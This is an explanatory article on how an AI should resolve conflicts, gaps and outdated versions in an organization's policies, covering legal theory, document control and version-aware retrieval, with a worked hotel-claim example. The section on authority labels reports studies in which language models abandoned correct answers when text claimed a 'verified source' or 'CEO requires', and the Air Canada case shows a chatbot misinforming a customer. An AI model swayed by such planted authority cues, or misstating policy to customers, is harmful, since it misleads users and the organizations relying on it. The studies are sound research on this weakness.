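# Resolving contradictions, gaps and outdated versions in an organization's policies: how an AI should do it

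## What policy conflicts, gaps and outdated versions are

Organizations run much of their work by written policies, such as rules on expenses, leave, data security and contract approval. Different departments write these documents in different years, and people rarely read them all together. So in a large organization, some rules will contradict each other, some will be out of date, and some cases will have no rule. Employees usually cope by asking a colleague who knows. An AI system that answers questions about the rules, or that pays claims and changes records under them, needs a method for handling these problems.

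Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) built a test of this situation, *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*. They broke the customer-service rules of four businesses (an airline, a retailer, a telecom company and a bank) into single facts and scattered them over handbooks, email threads, call recordings and spreadsheets. In some tasks they removed facts from the records, so that only a simulated client knew them. An AI system then had to build a customer-service agent that followed the rules. The best of these agents passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference agent that experts wrote. The score partly reflects engineering under a cost limit, as well as how well the systems worked out the rules. But the researchers traced part of the shortfall to the systems searching the records by keyword instead of reading them, and hardly questioning the client.

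### Basic terms

A policy is a written rule that someone with authority in the organization has adopted as binding. For example, a rule signed by the operations director requiring staff to travel by train in standard class is a policy, but a colleague's email recommending standard class is not. People also use the word for the whole document, as in "expense policy, version 3". An authoritative document is one that the organization has adopted through its own approval process, unlike drafts, informal guidance and commentary.

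Two rules conflict when they are both valid and apply to the same facts, but cannot both be followed. Suppose a privacy policy requires recruiters to delete rejected applicants' papers after six months, while a records policy requires them to keep all recruitment papers for two years. Once six months have passed, recruiters cannot follow both policies.

A gap is a case for which the policies give no answer, or no single answer. For example, suppose a leave policy grants five days off after the death of a parent, spouse or child, and an employee loses the aunt who raised her. The policy doesn't cover her case. If the policy instead granted leave for the death of "close family" without defining the term, it could be read as either including or excluding her aunt.

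The version in force is the version of a document that binds on a given date. A new version may take effect some time after it is approved. If a board approves a new parking policy on 10 December to take effect on 1 January, the old one still binds on 20 December, even if the new text is already on the intranet. An outdated version is still useful for judging what people did while it was in force.

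Supersession is the replacement of one document or version by a later one, in whole or in part. A new remote-work policy, for example, might replace the fourth chapter of a staff handbook and leave the other chapters in force. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* (Relac, 2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit repeal. Repeal is explicit when the rule-maker enacts a statement that the old provision no longer holds, and implicit when a reader concludes that a later rule has displaced an earlier one because the two are incompatible. In an organization's policies, a line such as "this version replaces version 3" serves as explicit repeal. Without such a line, the old document can stay in the library for years with nothing on it to show that it is no longer in force. Some new versions also carry a transitional clause, which sets which version applies to matters that began before the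 change.

### Overlap and conflict

Two rules overlap when both cover the same facts, and most overlaps are harmless. For example, one rule may require a receipt for any expense above $25, while another requires a manager's approval for any expense above $100. An employee with a $150 dinner bill can follow both rules by getting the approval and attaching the receipt.

International lawyers have long worked on this distinction, because treaties accumulate much as company policies do. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, separates "relationships of interpretation" from "relationships of conflict" in *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006). In a relationship of interpretation, one rule clarifies, applies or updates the other, and both apply together. In a relationship of conflict, the two rules lead to incompatible decisions, "so that a choice must be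 made between them". The Commission adds a principle of harmonization: where several rules bear on one issue, the reader should as far as possible interpret them as a single set of compatible obligations. On this view, rules conflict only when a fair reading cannot make them compatible. The distinction doesn't depend on who made the rules, so it applies to company policies as well as treaties.

Some rules only seem to conflict. Earlier work treated "you must cook on Monday" and "helping cook in the morning is optional" as a conflict, and let the more specific instruction override the other. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) argue that the two are compatible, because any kind of cooking satisfies the duty to cook. Likewise, a rule that staff must take a security course every year is compatible with one that makes the phishing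 course optional. But a ban on a general kind of act covers every specific act of that kind, so "no gifts from suppliers" does conflict with "calendars from suppliers are acceptable". An AI comparing rules must therefore check whether each one requires, forbids or permits an act, as well as what subject they share.

On a narrow definition, only duties can conflict, because a person can always comply with a prohibition by not using a permission that contradicts it. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, rejects that definition because it stops lawyers from applying their usual conflict rules to a permission, even where the parties meant the permission to prevail as an exception. Vranes prefers a "test of violation" that goes back to the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. Roughly, two rules conflict if obeying or making use of one would breach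 the other. This wider definition suits company policies better because they contain many allowances and exceptions. "Following" a permission here therefore includes acting on it.

### Total and partial conflict

Conflicts also differ in how many cases they affect. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross sorted them by comparing the grounds of application of the two rules, meaning all the acts to which each applies. Olson and colleagues restate his three types:

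- In a total-total conflict the grounds are identical. One rule requires visitors to wear a badge on site and another forbids it.
- In a total-partial conflict one rule's grounds lie wholly inside the other's, as with the ban on suppliers' gifts and the permission for calendars.
- In an intersection, each rule also covers cases that the other does not. Relac gives the example of a ban on stopping cars in front of military bases and a duty to stop at red lights, which clash only at a red light in front of a base.

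In a total conflict, there is no case in which both rules can apply, so one has to give way entirely. In a partial conflict, each rule still governs the cases outside the overlap. If a narrower rule falls entirely within a broader one, it may be an exception to it. That reading has less support when the rules only partly overlap, because neither is a narrower version of the other. Partial conflicts are also easier to miss, because two documents can be in force for years before a case falls under both rules.

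Kelsen used the term "partial conflict" differently, for a duty to pay in cash and a duty to pay by card. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) explains that this conflict is partial because the two duties disagree about only one part of the act, the means of payment. Ross's sense is more useful for policies because it depends on which cases are affected.

Lawyers have three maxims for resolving conflicts that remain after a fair reading: the higher rule prevails over the lower, the specific over the general, and the later over the earlier.

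### How policies reach an AI system

A language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and agents, works from what it learned in training and from its context, which is all the text the software passes to it for a task. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history as parts of that context. An organization's policies can reach the model by any of these four routes.

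The simplest way to give a model a policy is to put it in the system instructions, the text a developer supplies before the conversation begins. τ²-bench, an earlier test of customer-service agents, gives the agent the airline's, retailer's or telecom company's policy this way. *Cortex* (2026) describes a set-up with the policy in a developer message and the date of the conversation in a separate system message. Without the date, no reader could work out which version is in force. This method suits a single policy of moderate length. Larger collections usually need retrieval, a search step that picks passages from a document store and gives them to the model to answer from.

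Tool results are a third route. A tool is a program the model can call, such as an expense system, and its reply may contain a rule in the form of a spending limit or an error message. The last route is an agent's saved notes. Anthropic describes agents that write notes to a memory outside the context and load them later. A note of the hotel limit made in March can be wrong by October. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems and found that none enforced the revocation of old policies in every case.

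The route by which a policy reaches the model affects how much weight the model should give it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source, starting with its own root rules, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and default guidelines. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates it to them. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to these rules in the August 2026 revision.) A policy retrieved through a search tool therefore binds the model only because the developer has told the model to follow the policy library.

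However, this ranking sorts messages, and an organization's problem is usually with documents. Two contradictory passages from the same search have the same delegated authority. The *Model Spec*'s rule that a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level doesn't help either, because the order in which passages reach the model is unrelated to the order in which the organization adopted them.

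### How retrieval works

In the most common form of retrieval, software first cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar wording and meaning get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the software turns it into a vector as well and compares it with every passage, often by cosine similarity:

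similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The software passes the highest-scoring passages to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Keyword search, the older alternative, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

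Neither calculation accounts for whether a passage is still valid or where it came from. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when an organization amends a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline. Ordinary retrieval also ranks passages from different repositories together as if they were comparable, which *W-RAG* (2026) identifies as a problem for company documents. A passage from a chat archive can then outrank a signed policy. Developers can add version labels and access rules, but *ContextNest* (2026) argues that these belong to a separate layer that retrieval does not provide.

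A large number of documents is a difficulty in itself. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *$\tau$-Knowledge*, built a simulated bank with 698 documents and gave the agent a search tool that returned ten at a time. The average task required 18.6 documents, so a single search could not return them all, and the agent did not see a rule unless one of its queries matched it.

In another configuration, agents could browse the documents as files. Browsing can expose folder names and timestamps, which Anthropic regards as useful signals, but agents do not reliably act on them. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested agents on the records of a simulated company. Two of its questions depended on dates and small marks in the data that showed which record was right, and agents answered them correctly once in 72 runs.

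### The hotel claim

An invented expense claim involves most of these problems. A salesperson based in California booked a non-refundable hotel room on 20 September 2026 for a trade fair from 6 to 8 October. The room cost $290 a night for two nights, or $580 in total. An AI that handles expenses has to work out how much the company should pay, and it finds six documents.

| Document | Status | Rule | Payment under it |
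|---|---|---|---|
| A. Expense policy, version 3 | In force from January 2025 | Cap of $250 a night | $500 |
| B. Expense policy, version 4 | Approved 1 September 2026, in force from 1 October 2026; replaces version 3; no transitional clause | Cap of $220 a night | $440 |
| C. Sales team addendum | Dates from 2024; never withdrawn | Up to $320 a night at trade fairs | $580 |
| D. Finance FAQ | Undated | $300 is "usually fine" | $580 |
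| E. Expense policy, version 5 | Draft | Cap of $200 a night | $400 |
| F. Rule on policies | No approval on file for C | Group policies prevail over team documents unless the finance director approved an exception | None of its own |

Versions 3 and 4 do not strictly conflict, because version 4 replaces version 3 and they are never in force on the same day. But the booking falls under version 3 and the stay under version 4, and without a transitional clause it is unclear which version governs. The addendum covers only hotel nights at trade fairs, all of which the caps also cover, so if it binds at all, its conflict with the caps is total-partial, between a permission and a prohibition. A search for "hotel limit trade fair" might well put the addendum first because it contains the words "trade fair". California matters because an employer's legal duties towards its staff can depend on where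 they work.

### The order of work

The sequence of the steps matters. An AI that compares all six documents straight away will find a "conflict" between version 4 and the draft of version 5, although a draft binds nobody. It saves effort, and some errors, to settle what binds before asking what prevails:

1. Authority: establish which documents the organization has adopted as binding.
2. Version: find the version of each that is in force on the relevant dates.
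3. Timing: decide which version governs a matter that began before a change.
4. Conflict: read the remaining rules together and, where they cannot all be followed, determine which prevails.
5. Law: check the result against the law that binds the organization.
6. Gaps: identify what the policies leave open and whether a neighbouring rule or the policy's purpose can fill it.
7. Asking: take whatever is still open to a person with the authority to decide it.

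## Deciding which documents count as policy

When deciding which documents count as policy, the AI should check a document's origin first and its wording last. A search for "hotel limit" may return a signed policy, a training slide and a chat message, all as plain text. Their wording won't reliably show which of them is binding, because a colleague's chat message ("you must book through the portal") can sound as firm as any policy.

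### Five tests of authority

The AI should first check whether the issuer had authority over the document's subject. That authority usually comes from a board resolution, a list of delegated powers or a policy about policies, and it covers only certain subjects. A head of IT, for example, may be able to set password rules but not hotel rates. If the issuer had no authority over the subject, a signature doesn't make the document policy.

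The AI should next check whether the document was approved through the organization's own procedure. The evidence might be a signature, the minutes of a meeting or an entry in an approval system. The word "approved" in a file name is weak evidence, since anyone can type it. A missing record doesn't settle whether the document was approved, so the AI should report that it found no record of approval, rather than that nobody approved it.

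The organization must also have published the rule to the people it binds. Suppose the finance director signs a new meal limit, but the only copy is in a folder that staff cannot open. The director has adopted the rule, but it would be unfair to reject an employee's claim under it. An AI that finds such a rule should tell the policy owner before enforcing it.

A document that passed these tests years ago may no longer be binding, so the fourth test is whether the organization still lists it as in force. How easily an AI can check this depends on how the organization marks its versions.

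Finally, the AI has to check each passage for binding language, because approved policies often include advice and examples as well as rules. "Must" and "may not exceed" create duties, while "we recommend" and "usually" do not. Permissions are binding too. If staff "may claim up to $60 for dinner", the company has to pay a valid claim for $55.

### Binding rules and guidance in US law

American administrative law has a well-developed version of this distinction, because federal agencies issue both binding regulations and large amounts of explanation. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015) describes the usual procedure for making a binding rule, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, invites public comments, and must consider and answer the significant ones. It then issues the rule with a short statement of its basis and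 purpose. Rules made this way have the force of law. Interpretive rules, which tell the public how an agency reads the law, can skip this procedure, but they do not have the force of law.

*Perez* was about whether an agency needs notice and comment to change its interpretation of a regulation. In 1999 and 2001 the Department of Labor advised that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. It took the opposite view in 2006, under new regulations, and reversed itself again in 2010 without inviting comments. A trade association argued that such a large change in interpretation in effect amended the regulation, and so required notice and comment. The Court disagreed, because working out what a regulation means doesn't change its wording, as an amendment would. An agency must use the same procedure to amend a rule as it used to issue it. Since interpretive rules can be issued without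 notice and comment, they can be changed without it too.

Guidance can carry weight even when it isn't binding. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944), seven employees of a packing plant claimed overtime for nights spent on call in the company's fire hall. A federal official had published a bulletin on when waiting counts as work. The Court held that the bulletin did not bind judges, but that they could look to it for guidance. Its weight would depend on how thorough and well reasoned it was, and whether it was consistent with earlier and later statements. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reports that this approach survived the Court's 2024 decision to end a stronger form of deference, though appeals courts differ on how much weight it gives agencies.

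Courts sometimes go further and follow an agency's reading of its own regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limits this to regulations that remain ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary tool of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable and represent the agency's official position, issued by people who make policy for the agency and in a form it uses for policy. The Court gave a mid-level official's speech and an informal memo about a phone call as examples that don't qualify.

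How far official commentary binds is still unsettled. In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to reconsider the deference that judges owe to the official commentary on federal sentencing guidelines, according to *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that the justices seemed skeptical at the hearing of arguments for ending that deference.

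### What carries over to a company

The most useful principle for a company is that a document explaining a rule cannot amend it. If a policy caps dinner at $50, a finance FAQ that gives the limit as $60 is wrong, even if it is newer. To raise the cap, the company has to change the policy through the same procedure it used to adopt it. The *Skidmore* factors and the requirement that an interpretation be an official position also apply to companies almost unchanged.

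A company can often adopt an expense policy without consulting anyone, unlike a government agency that must put a proposed rule through notice and comment. The company's approval procedure may be brief or unwritten. If it is unwritten, an AI has to infer it from practice, for example by checking who signed earlier policies.

Another difference is that judges have the last word on what a regulation means, so they can treat an agency's view as advice. Inside a company, the policy owner normally has the last word, so an AI should give the owner's official ruling more weight than *Skidmore* gives an agency's. The *Kisor* conditions fit this better. Under them, the AI would follow the ruling where the policy is unclear and the reading is reasonable, and question it where it contradicts the plain text. An AI can also do what Justice Elena Kagan recommended in that case: "Want to know what a rule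 means? Ask its author." Kagan added that this works less well when the author never foresaw the problem or when a long time has passed.

However, Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Perez* that if courts defer to guidance, people have to obey it just as they obey a binding rule, although it never went through the procedure for one. Similarly, if an AI decides every claim by a company's FAQ, the FAQ becomes the policy and whoever edits it makes the rules.

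### What informal documents are good for

Drafts, FAQs, training slides, chat messages and managers' emails can help show what a policy means, but they cannot create a duty by themselves. Suppose a policy covers "reasonable" meal costs, and a finance FAQ gives $60 a day as an example. The FAQ is good evidence of what "reasonable" means, so an AI can use it to answer an employee who asks whether $55 a day is covered. The answer should cite the policy as the rule and the FAQ as support for that interpretation.

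Some documents are better evidence of what a policy means than others. Training slides that have explained a rule the same way for five years are better evidence than one chat message. An earlier draft of an adopted policy can show that its drafters considered a wording and dropped it. A draft of the next version reveals little about the current one, because the organization may be planning a change.

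Managers' emails need more care, because an email can be an opinion or a decision. "I think $300 is fine" is an opinion. But if the policy allows managers to approve spending above the limit, a manager who writes "approved, go ahead and book" is using that power, and the approval settles that one case. The AI has to check what power the sender was using, as well as the format of the message.

### When outsiders rely on an informal page

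These tests establish an organization's own rules, but they do not settle what it owes a customer it has misinformed. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week of the first purchase, but the airline refused the discount.

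In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Such a claim requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

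The tribunal's decision does not support trade-press accounts that blame an outdated policy for the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers made no finding about the cause of the error. The accounts may have originated with an airline representative, who had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. That statement does not show that the answer had ever been correct.

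The airline also relied on its tariff, its formal contract with passengers, but did not produce the relevant text. Rivers therefore held that it had not proved a contractual defense. An AI that refuses a request under a policy should likewise be able to show the passage it relies on.

The ruling comes from one province and one area of law, so other courts may decide differently. Still, if a customer lost money by following the organization's own page, an AI that handles refunds should pass the case to a person with authority to settle it, even if it has found the correct policy. It should also report the page for correction.

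### How language models respond to labels of authority

Experiments give reasons for caution about having an AI apply the five tests by reading each document and judging how official it looks. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. Seven of the models dropped between 44.7% (GPT-5.4) and 87.5% (Grok-4.20) of the answers they had originally got right, while Gemini-3.1-Pro dropped only 0.6%.

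In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified source" changed the most. When a user claiming to be an expert backed the same wrong answers, GPT-5.4 made slightly fewer errors than with no note, but the "verified source" raised its error rate by 34.5 percentage points. So a model that resists pressure from users may still accept a wrong answer from a document.

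The test used trivia and a single note, with no live search, so the rates may not hold for policy questions. The models could already answer the trivia correctly, but a company's hotel cap is usually absent from a model's training data, so the model has less basis for doubting a page headed "official limit". *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites related earlier work on instructions, in which phrases such as "CEO requires" influenced models more than the system role did.

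In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory facts about invented people, places and products, with each fact attributed to an invented source. The models generally favored government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. This is a problem for companies, where an old limit may remain in a dozen slides and FAQs while the current one appears in a single policy. Most of the models also rarely chose the option "can't be answered", even though they had too little information to resolve the contradiction.

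### A register of approved documents

The alternative is a register that lists the organization's binding documents, with the owner, approver, approval date, scope and status of each. Only a few people should be able to edit it. Software can then look up the source of every retrieved passage in the register before the model sees it, and pass guidance to the model separately, as evidence of what the policies mean. Describing a page as official in its own text does not change its status.

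The US government has tried listing its guidance publicly. A 2019 executive order told agencies to put all guidance in effect into a "single, searchable, indexed database", according to AMWA, an association of water agencies. Agencies also had to state on their websites that guidance lacks the force of law. A 2021 order reversed the restrictions on guidance. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026), a critical report by an advocacy group, counts more than 73,000 federal guidance materials in fall 2020 and almost 110,000 by summer 2022. Because listing every non-binding document is a large job, a company can instead list its binding documents and treat the rest as guidance by default.

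A label on the guidance itself would also help human readers. Congress Docket's *Guidance Clarity Act of 2025* (2025) summarizes a bill before Congress that would require agencies to put such a statement on the first page. For an AI, a label in the text is less dependable than a register entry, because anyone who can edit the page can change the label.

A register is reliable only if people keep it up to date. If someone approves a policy but forgets to enter it, the software will treat a binding rule as guidance. An AI should therefore report any unlisted document that looks like a policy. It can search minutes and emails for signs of approval and propose an entry for a person to confirm. If an organization has no register, the AI can apply the five tests itself, cite its evidence for each, and treat the result as provisional until the policy owner confirms it.

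### The hotel claim

Document C, the sales team's addendum, does not count as policy for now, because document F requires the finance director's approval to override a group policy and none is on file. C still needs that approval even though nobody withdrew it. The record may be missing, so the AI should set C aside and note the question for the finance director. Document D, the finance FAQ, has no recorded approval, and "usually fine" is not binding language. D doesn't help interpret the cap either, because $250 or $220 is unambiguous, though it may suggest that finance often grants exceptions. Document E is a draft, so it has no bearing on the claim. Unless an approval for C turns up, A, B and F apply, and the payment under the company's own rules is $500 or $440.

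## Marking versions so that the current one is found

Once an AI knows which documents count as policy, it has to find the version of each that was in force on the relevant date. The text rarely shows which version that is, because two versions may differ by a single figure and both may carry a valid signature. So the AI needs dates and labels recorded when the organization adopted each version. Quality managers call this document control and have practiced it for decades.

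### Document control

ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, is the best-known source of document-control rules. Archimuse's *Literary Warrant for Functional Requirement #10a* quotes the 1987 edition, which already required companies to have authorized staff approve documents before issue and to promptly remove obsolete documents from everywhere they were used.

Clause 7.5 of the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 is more general. It requires organizations to identify each document (for example by title, date or reference number), review and approve it, make it available where people need it, and control changes to it. A new edition came out on 16 September 2026, according to Global ACI, an international association of accreditation bodies. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes the changes as mostly editorial.

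Written before the standard was published, Omnex's *What's Changing in ISO 9001:2026* (2026) explains that the new wording requires policies and procedures to "be available as documented information" and records to be available as evidence. An organization updates a policy when its rules change, but it should never update a record, such as a signed approval.

The standard for medical-device makers, ISO 13485:2016, has more specific rules on old versions. ISO 13485 Expert lists seven controls in its clause 4.2.4. Device makers must:

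- approve documents before issue
- review, update and re-approve them as needed
- identify changes and the current revision status
- make the relevant versions available where people work
- keep documents legible and easy to identify
- prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents
- label any obsolete documents they keep

An AI that looks up policies in a search index can still use an old policy if the company removes it from the intranet menu but leaves the file in the index.

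The United States used to have its own document-control rule for device makers, section 820.40 of the federal regulations. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a set of answers from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, explains that a revised regulation incorporating ISO 13485:2016 took effect on 2 February 2026. eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the online text of the federal rules, marks that section "Reserved", and it is now blank.

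However, the old rule was still easy to find. In June 2026, a stored copy of FindLaw's *§ 21.820.40 Document controls* (2025) still gave its full text, with a note that it was current as of 2 January 2025. The note was accurate, and FindLaw also warned readers to check for later changes. But an AI that retrieved only the passage on obsolete documents would have missed the note and the warning, and would have cited an outdated rule.

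An organization can remove old versions from use and still keep them. Under an audit manual that FDA published in 2024, auditors had to check that device makers kept at least one obsolete copy of each controlled document for the lifetime of the device, and for at least two years after the product's release. (MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP Audit Preparation Guide* reports that a revised manual replaced this one in February 2026.) A company likewise needs its old expense policies, because someone may question a claim long after the rules have changed.

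### Full and partial replacement

The internet's technical standards are published in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which has a simple system for labeling replacements. The editors do not alter an RFC after publication. Instead, a new RFC lists the older ones it affects at the top of its first page. "Obsoletes" means the new document replaces the old one completely. "Updates" means it changes or adds to the old one, which otherwise remains in effect.

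RFC 8446 defined version 1.3 of the encryption protocol TLS in 2018. It obsoleted RFC 5246, which had defined version 1.2, and updated RFC 6066, which covers extensions to the protocol. The RFC index adds "Obsoleted by" and "Updated by" to the entries for the older documents, so a reader who starts with an old document can find the new one.

"Updates" doesn't identify which passages changed, but a company can be more precise. If a remote-work policy replaces the fourth chapter of a staff handbook, the policy's record should name that chapter, and the software should put an end date only on that chapter's passages. Putting an end date on the whole handbook would retire rules that still apply. Without an end date, the old chapter would keep appearing in search results.

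### A minimal record

Seven fields are enough for most policies. The last column shows how the expense policy from the hotel claim might look.

| Field | What it is for | Expense policy, version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whom to ask about errors and meaning | Finance director |
| Status | Separates drafts from approved documents | Approved |
| Approval date | When the organization adopted the version | 1 September 2026 |
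| Effective date | The first day it binds | 1 October 2026 |
| End date | The last day it binds | None yet |
| Replaces | The earlier version, and which part of it | Version 3, in full |
| Scope | The people, places and subjects it covers | All staff; travel expenses |

The approval date and the effective date need separate fields because they can be weeks apart. The old U.S. device rule required both dates in every change record. Brazil's device regulator requires manufacturers to keep a master list of approved and effective documents, according to the FDA manual. The register of binding documents described above is similar to that list and is a good place to keep these fields.

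When the owner approves version 4, the software should also enter 30 September 2026 as the end date of version 3. Otherwise both versions will appear to be in force from 1 October. It is better to have software work out which version is current from the dates than to use a "current" status, which someone would have to change on the right day.

### When a rule binds and when the system learned of it

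A policy library has two kinds of dates: the period when a rule is in force and the date when the library received it. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, traces the distinction to a 1985 classification by Snodgrass and Ahn and notes that the SQL:2011 database standard later adopted it.

The difference between a policy's effective date and its upload date matters when the upload is late. Suppose a company extends parental leave from 16 to 20 weeks from 1 March, but nobody uploads the new policy until 15 March. On 10 March, an AI tells an employee that she can take 16 weeks. The AI should answer 20 weeks if she asks in April what she was entitled to on 10 March. If her manager asks why it originally said 16, it should explain that the library contained only the old policy at the time.

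To answer both questions, the software needs to search on two conditions:

effective date ≤ d ≤ end date

recorded date ≤ k

Here d is the day the question is about, and k is the day for which we reconstruct the library's contents. A blank end date counts as later than any d. k is today for the April question and 10 March for the manager's question.

This works only if the software adds new entries instead of overwriting old ones. If the old leave policy gets an end date on 15 March and the software overwrites the blank field, nobody can later show what the library contained on 10 March.

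Some advice on keeping AI systems up to date uses only the second kind of date. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information* recommends recording when the system took in each document and flagging those older than a set limit. That is reasonable for information that tends to go stale with age, but a policy may still be binding five years after it was uploaded, or may have expired by the next day.

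### Why similarity search returns old versions

Similarity search scores the old and new versions of a rule almost equally. When Yadav tested 98 labeled pairs of statements, pairs that contradicted each other had an average cosine similarity of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for pairs that restated the same fact. Changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. A similarity threshold therefore can't separate harmless duplicates from superseded rules.

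The model then receives both versions and has to choose. In four sets of 20 to 30 questions about changes to software, Yadav found that a small model with plain retrieval gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer. When the model was allowed to decline, the rate fell to between 5% and 30%, partly because it also declined questions it could have answered.

It is safer to keep old versions out of the results than to rely on the model to ignore them. Ouyang and colleagues (2025) built HoH, a large benchmark of questions about real-world facts that had changed. They found that outdated passages distracted models from the correct information and could mislead them even when the current passage was available.

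Yadav's remedy is a memory system called MemStrata, which stores a fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata closes the old entry. In the same tests, it gave the old value in at most 3% of cases.

Yadav works for the company behind MemStrata. The test facts followed simple templates with one changing value, while real policies are messier. The system also treats whatever arrives last as current, so an expense policy uploaded a month before its effective date would replace the one still in force.

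### Search that takes versions into account

Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, built a retrieval system around document versions. It prepares the documents in several steps:

1. A language model reads the first pages of each document and extracts its title, type and version.
2. The software groups the versions of each document and puts them in order.
3. It cuts the documents into passages and labels each passage with its version.
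4. It records what changed between consecutive versions, either from a published change log or by comparing the texts.

A model classifies each question as being about content, which versions exist, or a change. If the question is about the content of a particular version, the system searches only the passages labeled with that version. For the other two kinds, it can consult the stored list of versions and changes.

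In a test of 100 questions about 34 software documentation files, totaling more than 700 pages, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly. Plain retrieval answered 58% correctly, and GraphRAG, which links the people, things and ideas mentioned across documents, answered 64%.

Those scores cover all 100 questions, but only 60 depended on the version. On those 60, VersionRAG got 54 right and plain retrieval 23. On the other 40, the scores were almost equal, at 36 and 35. The hardest questions were the ten about changes that no change log mentioned. VersionRAG got six right, GraphRAG one and plain retrieval none.

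The benchmark is small and contains no company policies. VersionRAG scored 90% only with the strongest of the three models tested. With the weakest, it scored 55% and plain retrieval scored 47%. Newer models would probably do better at sorting the questions, but they would still need documents with clear version labels.

VersionRAG cannot match calendar dates to versions, which is a more important limitation for policies. It could look up the hotel cap in version 3, but not the cap that applied on 25 September. The effective and end dates in the minimal record show which version applied on a given date.

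### Filtering, re-ranking and instructions

There are three main ways to make an AI use the right version. The software can remove the wrong versions before the search, lower their ranking afterwards, or leave them in and tell the model to prefer the newest.

Filtering is the most reliable method if the dates are correct. The AI first works out which day the question is about, using today's date if the question doesn't imply another. The software then searches only approved versions in force on that day. A wrong end date can hide a binding rule, and nothing in the search results will reveal the mistake, so the software should check each document's history for days with no version in force, or with two. The AI should report any such days to the policy owner instead of guessing.

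Re-ranking is more forgiving, because a wrongly dated document can still appear lower in the results. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes this formula:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × time + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × links

Time measures how fresh the passage is, confidence measures how reliable the system rates it, and links measure how well connected it is to other passages. On an artificial set of 258 policy passages and 138 questions, this method reduced the share of outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%. The top result was correct 62.0% of the time, compared with 31.0% for plain similarity search.

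However, the default settings suit policies poorly. The time score halves every 30 days while a document is valid and is fixed at 0.05 when it is not, so after about 130 days a policy still in force scores lower on time than an expired one. Confidence also halves every 30 days if nobody uses the document, so a rarely needed rule on bereavement leave could become "dormant" within three months. Anyone using this method for policies should keep the validity dates and turn off the decay.

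Telling the model to prefer the newest version is the easiest method to set up, but also the weakest. It fails if the search returns only the old version or the passages have no dates. Visible labels seem to help. When Yadav removed a text marker of this kind from an earlier benchmark, the comparison systems' accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points. But agents often miss such clues, as they did in the *Era by Eon* test described earlier.

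For binding policies, the best choice is to filter by date and print the version and dates at the top of each passage as a second safeguard. Re-ranking is more useful for guidance and chat messages, which rarely have an end date.

### When the newest version is the wrong one

An AI that always uses the newest version of a policy will give the wrong answer in several common situations. The newest file may be a draft, an approved policy that hasn't taken effect yet, or an old policy that got a new date when someone copied it into a new folder.

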